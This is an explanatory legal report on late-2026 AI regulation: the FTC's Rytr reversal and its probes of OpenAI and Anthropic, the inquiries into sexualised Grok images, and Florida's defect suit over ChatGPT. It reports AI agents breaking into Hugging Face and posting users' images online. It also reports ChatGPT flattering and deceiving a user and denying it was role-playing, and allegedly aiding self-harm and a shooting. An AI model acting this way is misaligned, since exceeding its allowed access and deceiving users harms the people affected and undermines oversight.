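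In September 2024, the FTC's Democratic majority accused Rytr of deception and unfairness, over the dissents of Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. The deception charge was that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. American law has long allowed such a charge against, for example, a manufacturer that gives retailers false labels. The unfairness charge was that the template was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, that shoppers could not avoid being misled by them, and that the template had little or no legitimate use, since an honest customer would not need invented details. Rytr settled without paying anything, and the final order of December 2024 barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

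The dissenters replied that people can use such a tool to draft honest reviews, just as they use AI to draft letters, and can correct the details before posting. The FTC had counted the reviews that customers generated, but it had not shown that anyone posted a false one or that any shopper lost money. Ferguson argued that the law does not prohibit a product merely because someone might use it to deceive others. He warned that the majority's approach would turn honest innovators into lawbreakers.

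That view prevailed on 22 December 2025, when the commission, now consisting of Ferguson and one other Republican, set the order aside. It cited the AI Action Plan and also held that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation. In its view, the possibility of misuse was not likely injury, and the earlier majority had given too little weight to the tool's benefits.

The FTC's reversal on Rytr seems right on the evidence, though its original theory had some legal basis. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts, even though fraudsters chose the victims. The site had processed more than $400 million in cheques from accounts that it later froze for fraud, and it had received many complaints. The FTC could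 therefore show that there were real losses and that the company knew about them and did too little. It had no comparable evidence against Rytr.

The Rytr decision made it harder for the FTC to bring an unfairness case against AI developers over what their customers do, but it did not give them immunity, because Neovi remains good law. The agency could hardly argue that a general-purpose model has no legitimate use, and it would probably need to prove that a developer knew of actual harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. The decision matters less when an AI agent causes harm that no user asked for, because the developer cannot blame a customer's misuse.

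The agency also kept bringing deception cases under Ferguson. In April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. The agency can bring such cases without arguing that customers might misuse the product, and the Action Plan did little to discourage them.

### The White House accord

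On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of the main American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some of the companies were already doing some of these things.

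The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, although the signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

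The accord could still have some legal effect through the law on deception. The FTC has treated a company's false claim to follow an industry code as deceptive, and made that allegation, among others, in a case that Google settled for $22.5 million in 2012. The agency could sue a signatory that falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls. It would find it much harder to act against a company that had simply missed a vague commitment.

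### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

A day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post had first reported the investigation that morning. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports emerged of AI agents going rogue.

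Those incidents probably did not start the investigation. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC was already investigating when OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the investigation began in the summer. The incidents may well have changed its direction and urgency, since the agency later asked specifically about security failures.

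Much of what is known about the investigations' scope comes from unnamed sources. One told the New York Times that the FTC would look for unfair or deceptive practices and would "probably" examine whether rogue agents had harmed consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). The agency was also reportedly hiring more technology staff for the work.

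On 14 October, the same day that eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. News of the demands came out the next day. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with them quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is considering a deception case as well as an unfairness one, because a deception case would require comparing what the companies promised with what they knew.

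The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays a CBS report. Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) lists METR among the organisations under investigation. But METR may only be a witness. It helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic hired it to review incidents involving Anthropic's agents, so it probably holds evidence that the FTC wants. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party AI organisations would come later, but did not name any.

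Companies that receive an FTC demand for information often face no further action. In an unrelated investigation of the advertising industry, the FTC sent demands to 17 firms before suing three large agency groups, according to *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026). A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

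In the latest known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demand and said people at other AI companies had received similar ones, but did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its planned stock-market listing to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. No FTC complaint against either company had been reported by early December.

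Anthropic also told investors that it expected the government to keep scrutinising it more than its rivals. Curi thinks the testimony demands appear to support this. They are weak evidence on their own, since other companies' staff received them too, but the context makes the suspicion reasonable. The administration was still defending its exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon work, which one court had found to be retaliation and another had not. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in early October accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and told the whole industry to report incidents immediately.

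Ferguson's statements do not clearly point to a lawsuit. He has said that unsafe AI systems should not come to market. He has also accused AI companies of frightening the public to win regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors, which he called a "moat." Someone with both views might prefer a case about misleading safety claims to one that set safety standards for the whole industry.

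### What the FTC could win

If the FTC sued and won, the main result would be an order. The agency can obtain one from a federal court or through its own administrative process, though most companies agree to one in a settlement. An FTC order typically lasts 20 years. It could forbid OpenAI or Anthropic from making unsupported safety claims and require a security programme with regular outside assessments. The companies would then be legally required to do some of what they promised in the White House accord.

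The FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can collect them when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as those on the data of children under 13, and the maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025. The agency used to ask federal courts to make companies repay consumers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency relied on did not allow this. The FTC can still seek repayment by first winning an administrative case and then going to court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

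This leaves the FTC in a weaker position than many states, which can demand penalties for a first offence. It also affects developers unevenly. Google, Meta and X are already under FTC privacy orders from earlier cases, so they could face large penalties for AI conduct that breaks those orders. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to be under any such orders.

An order to delete data or models could cost a developer far more than a fine. The FTC has ordered such deletions several times, on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law.

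| Year | Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | It deceived Facebook users to collect their data for political profiling | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo app | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, and face-recognition models built with users' pictures |
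| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2023 | Ring, Amazon's home-camera company | It let staff view private videos and used customers' videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos it had wrongly reviewed, and models derived from them |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Its face-recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

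These precedents give limited support for ordering a developer like OpenAI to destroy its models. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the case, and the other four companies settled, so no court had to decide whether to order an unwilling company to destroy a model. The models were also narrow. Everalbum could delete its face-recognition software and still have a photo app, whereas OpenAI's models are its main product. Developers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so full compliance could mean training a new one without the data, at enormous cost. A judge would probably look for a less drastic remedy than destroying the model.

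The remedy would also fit some claims better than others. In most of these cases, the company had obtained or used the data unlawfully, so the model was a product of the violation, which would not be true of a false advertisement about safety. The Rite Aid case is closer to a safety claim, because the FTC's complaint was about careless use of the technology. But the chain also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition, which shows how far a settlement can go beyond what a court might order.

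A disclosure by OpenAI in September 2026 may give the FTC a stronger basis for a claim about data. The company said that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times, Deutscher reports. The agents had taken the images from a training dataset that included users' prompts. Posting them looks more like an injury to consumers than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the direct victim of that attack was a company. The incident could support an order to delete the images or secure the dataset. To justify deleting the models as well, the FTC would probably have to show that OpenAI had no right to train on the images, for example because their owners had opted out. OpenAI has not said that any of them had.

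## Investigations in several countries over Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, public bodies in Europe, Asia and the United States began taking action over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, had been using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The European Commission, the Paris prosecutors, and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened or widened inquiries, and several Asian countries blocked the chatbot. By early December, Virginia and Oregon had sued, but European authorities had published no finding against X or xAI over the images.

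### Millions of images in under two weeks

Grok has its own account on X. In late December 2025, many users began replying to other people's photographs, tagging that account and typing an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures that showed children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes coming to physical harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse images, also said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

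The most quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued over earlier research. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times separately analysed nine days of posts and estimated that they included at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) says the newspaper found millions of apparently non-consensual images.

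The two totals are compatible, since the campaign group also counted men and children. The figure for children is much less precise because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group also judged the images by appearance and did not establish how many were altered photographs of real people. Even a tenth of 23,000 child sexual abuse images would be a great many, but the method does not support Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced "at least" 23,000.

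X first limited the account's image tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In later tests, Reuters still got Grok to make sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports.

### The European Commission's case

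The Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that puts extra duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the core of the case. These articles require such platforms to look for systemic risks in their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Platforms must do this every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

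According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to people's wellbeing. It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The second suspected failure should be easier to prove, because it depends on whether X submitted an adequate report in time. According to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping because X has its EU base in Ireland.

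If the Commission believes X broke the law, it will first issue preliminary findings. X can then inspect the file and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is not known to have issued preliminary findings on Grok, and Vergnolle was still writing about the investigation as open on 3 December.

Ten months without preliminary findings is not slow by the Commission's standards. On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, more than two and a half years after opening those proceedings in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

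### Ofcom's narrower investigation

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Like the Commission, it is examining the company's systems. The Act requires X to properly assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. When X announced its restrictions on Grok, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

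Ofcom then sent X legally binding demands for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom's researchers also carried out a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled. The audit should help to show whether the pictures that users reported were typical.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the related reporting and complaints duties. It had also been investigating whether X kept children away from pornography, and had found that users who had not proved they were adults could see some age-restricted material. X corrected this immediately. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that the flaw appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.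 Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to protect children and may return to them.

The narrowing does not clear X over the images, since intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material both count as illegal content. Ofcom is still deciding whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. If it finds such grounds, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

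In May, X made formal commitments to Ofcom on hate and terrorist material. Ofcom confirmed that these were separate from the Grok investigation, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*.

### The criminal inquiry in Paris

French prosecutors were already investigating X when the images appeared. In January 2025, Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, had complained that changes to X's algorithm reduced the diversity of views on the platform and that Musk was interfering in its management. A cybersecurity official filed a similar complaint. The prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that July and extended it in November, after Grok posted messages in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In January 2026 they added the sexualised images to the investigation.

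On 3 February, police searched X's Paris office. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* that Musk did not attend. X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack".

The prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges on 6 May. Their office, the Parquet de Paris (2026), listed nine suspected offences. Those most relevant to the images are complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and publishing algorithm-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Others concern the denial of crimes against humanity, the handling of personal data and the manipulation of X's systems.

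The office also asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, this step requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. It is not a conviction, and the judges may later drop the case. They can summon the suspects or, if the suspects stay away, issue a warrant with the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026), so Musk cannot block the step by staying in the United States. The judges had apparently not taken this step by late August, when Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was about to publish a book calling for it, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

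A charge of complicity generally requires proof that the accused knowingly helped someone else commit the offence. Launching the tool carelessly would not be enough, but continuing to offer it after learning of the abuse might be. According to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*, the French prosecutors say that experts they consulted believe safeguards could have prevented the images. That supports an argument that xAI was careless, but it is weaker evidence of what its executives knew or intended. Proving what a company knew is also a problem for prosecutors who want to charge one over a chatbot's advice.

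In March, the French prosecutors wrote to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial-markets regulator. They suggested that someone may have "deliberately orchestrated" the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*. This is only a suspicion, and neither agency is known to have acted on it.

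### Privacy regulators in Ireland and Britain

In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into images of Europeans made with Grok and published on X. The inquiry rests on data protection law. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and altering it with software is a form of processing, so the company needs a lawful basis for doing so, whether or not the result is obscene. The inquiry is separate from the regulator's 2024 court action over Grok's training data.

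The inquiry covers four articles of the GDPR, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm*. Articles 5 and 6 set out the basic principles of data protection and require a lawful basis for processing. Article 25 requires companies to design products with data protection in mind, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before especially risky processing. Two regulators could therefore both ask X what it did before launch to foresee the harm. X already had its EU base in Ireland, so it has no obvious way to raise the objection that defeated Italy's fine on OpenAI.

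Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in adequate safeguards. Ofcom's investigation covers only X, so the ICO is the British regulator investigating Grok's developer, xAI. Neither privacy regulator is known to have reached a decision.

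### American states, and the countries that blocked Grok

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the British law firm Macfarlanes, describes this inquiry as a close parallel to the European ones. California is not known to have sued over the images.

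Virginia and Oregon did sue, in the consumer-protection cases of 23 November. Virginia's claim about the marketing of "spicy mode" has an advantage over the European cases, because a court can examine how a company promoted a tool without deciding whether the tool belongs to a social network.

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did the same that week. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* mentions the first two bans. All three countries restored access by early February after X promised better safeguards, though Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again. The bans worked much like Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

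### Whether Grok is part of X

Most online-safety laws govern platforms where users share material with one another, a description that Grok only partly fits. People can use it through X, where its pictures can spread to millions of others, or through its own app and website, where a user may interact only with the chatbot. The same model could make the same illegal picture in either place, but the law may treat the two cases differently.

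| Law | Grok within X | Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | X must assess the risks if Grok is part of its service or a related system | Outside X's duties, unless the service counts as part of X or a related system |
| UK Online Safety Act | Duties apply to illegal images that users can share on X | No general duty over illegal images made in a private chat; age checks for pornography |
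| EU and UK data-protection law | Applies | Applies |
| French criminal law | Applies if a company knowingly helped to commit an offence | The same test, but there may be no public distribution |
| EU ban on nudification tools, from 2 December 2026 | Applies | Applies |

British law has the clearest gap. A chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if its users cannot share material with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is within the Act, images it makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. Ofcom (2026) said in February that this left it "currently unable to investigate" standalone Grok's creation of illegal images. It was still considering a narrower case against xAI over whether the service used effective age checks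 to keep children from pornography.

The DSA is less restrictive, because Article 34 covers risks from a platform's "related systems" as well as from the platform itself. Relying on this wording, Vergnolle examined the technical and corporate links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Either way, X should have assessed Grok's risks, but none of its three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk.

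Vergnolle also criticises the reports for treating child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item". She argues that if a platform can leave an integrated chatbot out of its reports, it can decide for itself how much of the law applies to it.

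Her argument is convincing for the Grok account on X. The account replied to X's users, took photographs from their posts and published its pictures on X, so it is hard to argue that it was not a related system. The Commission evidently takes a similar view, since it opened its case over "Grok's functionalities" in X. The argument is weaker for the separate app, which can work without X, because common ownership of X and xAI does not by itself make the app and X a single service.

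The annual reports are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a report written before the flood of images began in the last days of 2025 could not have described it. But Grok had been generating images on X since 2024, and the DSA requires a new assessment before a platform adds a function that could seriously increase its risks. X's most serious problem may therefore be that it made no such assessment in December 2025, if the Commission confirms this.

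X has not published a detailed answer on whether the DSA's duties cover Grok. It has publicly argued that it acted against abuse and that governments are attacking free speech. When Ofcom opened its case, Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress speech. xAI has blamed users. In July 2026 it sued a man it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The French technology site Developpez.com, in *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the neutral supplier of a tool.

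That defence might help against a charge of complicity, because a company that fights misuse is less likely to have intended it. It does not answer a case under the DSA or the Online Safety Act, since both laws require platforms to plan for users who try to break the rules. The staffing of Grok's safety team would count against the companies under these laws. The team apparently had two or three people for most of 2025, according to press reports that Vergnolle cites, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

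### The €120 million fine on X, and American support for its appeal

The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for transparency failures that did not involve Grok's output. It announced the decision in December 2025, just before the scandal, after a two-year investigation. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts were genuine and could expose them to scams, that X's advertising database was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers' access to public data.

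MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the DSA. The plan presumably concerns the breaches found in the December decision, since the Commission had made no finding about Grok.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the case. Brett Shumate, who heads the department's civil division, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" and of extending its authority to American companies that are not present or operating in its jurisdiction. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and would defend the fine in court. The application was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months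 (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The appeal could still affect the Grok investigation. X is unlikely to escape the DSA altogether by contesting jurisdiction, because it serves Europeans through an Irish company. But a ruling that limited the Commission's power over X's American affiliates could make it harder to hold xAI responsible for Grok. The Commission also has reason to prepare its next decision against X especially carefully, since it can expect to face both the company and the American government in court.

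### Why clearly illegal images have not brought a quick decision

Sexualised images of real children are illegal across Europe, and possessing an artificial one is a crime in Britain. Vergnolle therefore asks what regulators can achieve with more disputed content if they cannot enforce the law against these images. The question is fair, but proving that illegal images appeared on X is not enough. The Commission and Ofcom must also show that X's assessments or precautions were inadequate, which requires internal documents, technical evidence and a judgement about what the company could reasonably have done.

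Much of the material was also harder to classify legally than the images of children. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be degrading without meeting a legal definition of an intimate image. British law already prohibited sharing intimate images without consent, but creating or requesting them became an offence only on 6 February 2026, after the peak of the episode. Regulators that want to cover the whole episode have to sort millions of pictures under rules that were changing at the time.

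Ofcom has defended its pace by saying that enforcement typically takes months and that a fair process helps its decisions to "stick". The second point has some basis, since the Court of Rome annulled the fine on OpenAI. But these reasons do not explain every delay. Ofcom started sending formal demands in January and had done its own testing by the spring, yet in October it was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional notice.

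Ofcom's emergency powers were of little use once X had started to change the tool, because they apply only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In those cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it. Blocking X would also cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the images. Indonesia and Malaysia could move faster partly because they blocked only the chatbot and not the social network.

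American pressure may also have slowed the Commission, as Vergnolle fears, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Regnier said the DSA case over the fine would not change relations with Washington, and the Commission's findings against Meta in December show that it was still willing to act against large American platforms. The length of the Meta case suggests that ordinary procedure could explain much of the delay.

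### New restrictions and the EU ban on nudification tools

The pressure on X had some effect without a ruling. X restricted Grok's image editing within about two weeks of the first major press reports, and it repaired its age checks after Ofcom raised concerns. It is hard to say which government prompted the Grok restrictions, because they came days after the Asian bans and the opening of Ofcom's case, and on the same day that California announced its inquiry. Reuters' later tests also show that announced restrictions do not always work.

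Legislators responded more slowly, but their rules will last longer. The EU amended its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. Since 2 December, the regulation has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also postponed some of the Act's other obligations.

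The ban, which negotiators agreed in May, covers apps sold for undressing people and also prohibits putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The European Parliament had earlier proposed exempting systems with effective safeguards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result "an outright ban" on nudification apps. For a general-purpose model like Grok, it works more like a safety standard, because the developer can keep offering image tools if its precautions are reasonable. Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

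Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not enforced its existing laws. Her objection is strongest for Grok on X, which the DSA probably covered from the start. The ban adds more for standalone chatbots because it applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it, so a regulator would not have to prove that the chatbot was part of a social network. But the ban is not retroactive, so the Commission still has to judge X's conduct in the winter of 2025–26 under the DSA.

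## Florida's claim that ChatGPT is a defective product

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Much of the case concerns misleading advertising, as do the suits other states filed later. But Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a defective product, in the same legal sense as a heater without an automatic shut-off. No court is known to have ruled on that claim. The case spent the summer in federal court while the two sides argued over which court should hear it, and Florida has since asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. A separate criminal investigation concerns ChatGPT's part in a mass shooting.

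### Ten counts against OpenAI and Altman

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants, including the nonprofit foundation that governs the group and the companies that own its technology and run ChatGPT. It contains ten counts, the first four under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Altman is a defendant in every count except fraud.

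| Count | Claim | What Florida says the defendants did |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | Offered a dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Held users, including children, to take-it-or-leave-it terms while misleading them about safety |
| III | Deceptive practices | Advertised ChatGPT as safe, capable and properly tested, and made it seem human |
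| IV | Unfair practices (children's data) | Collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| V | Negligence | Took too little care over design, testing and warnings |
| VI | Gross negligence | Ignored dangers they knew about, for profit |
| VII | Strict liability (design defect) | Released a chatbot with an unsafe design |
| VIII | Strict liability (failure to warn) | Gave no adequate warning of known hazards |
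| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| X | Public nuisance | Endangered health and safety across the state |

Florida's consumer-protection statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the state needs another legal basis if it wants a jury to award money for them. That probably explains counts V to VIII. Strict liability is the most attractive basis for a claimant because a maker is responsible for a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

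Florida is asking for damages, including punitive damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer statute. It also wants permanent orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without verified parental consent.

Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quotes a reply, apparently from OpenAI, saying that pointing to the company's safety work "will not bring a child back, but we're committed to getting this right". OpenAI has explained its legal position more fully in private suits over the same shooting.

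### What Florida alleges

Florida alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT to families as safe while knowing that it was not. The company advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but according to the complaint, the free version had no age check, and the parental controls introduced in September 2025 work only if a family links its accounts. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers, ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then a personalised plan for drug use, a restricted diet or self-injury.

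The Florida Attorney General also describes about a dozen people whom ChatGPT allegedly drew into delusions or helped to harm themselves or others. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death and wrote a note for him. Six days later, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University (FSU). Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the shooting, had allegedly asked ChatGPT how many victims would attract national attention and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly told him how to operate his handgun.

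Florida's most specific allegation of carelessness concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

Florida takes most of this evidence second-hand from news articles, published studies and the still unproven allegations of others suing OpenAI. That is acceptable in a complaint, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the alleged facts are true, but it would not be enough at trial. Florida names five people who used GPT-4o, but Ikner is not one of them, so it has not yet connected its account of rushed testing to the shooting that killed people in Florida.

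The research is also uneven. One of the studies on teenage dependence drew on Reddit posts about companion chatbots. A medical study found that people using AI misdiagnosed themselves about as often as people without it. This undermines advertisements for ChatGPT as a health adviser but does not show that it made anyone worse off. The evidence for "cognitive decline" is weaker. A small study of brain activity found less engagement among people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it could not establish lasting damage.

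### What makes the design defective

To win on its design-defect count, Florida must prove that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective when OpenAI released it, and that the defect caused an injury for which the state can recover. Florida must therefore identify something in the design that produced ChatGPT's harmful answers or made them more dangerous.

Florida argues that several of ChatGPT's features combine to draw vulnerable people into long conversations and then affirm whatever they say, while the lack of age checks leaves children exposed. ChatGPT speaks in the first person and imitates emotion, which encourages users to confide in it. Its memory, on by default, makes later replies more personal. It also suggests ways to continue the conversation, and it tends to agree with users and flatter them, a trait known as sycophancy.

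Allan Brooks's case illustrates the argument better than the shooting does. ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had broken modern cryptography, and told him to buy a subscription to continue the work. When Brooks asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

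Florida law has two tests for a defective design, and the complaint uses both. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Florida says nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. That argument is persuasive if a homework tool offers a teenager help with a suicide note, but less so for Ikner's questions, because a person who asks how a gun works presumably expects an answer.

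Under the second test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. To show this, Florida relies partly on OpenAI's own statements that AI could cause human extinction, but those concern much more powerful future systems, and no jury could treat extinction as an injury that ChatGPT has caused. The state would do better to compare the risks and benefits of individual features, because the benefits of the whole chatbot are enormous and hard to weigh. For example, few users would lose much if ChatGPT stopped encouraging a suicidal person to keep talking to it.

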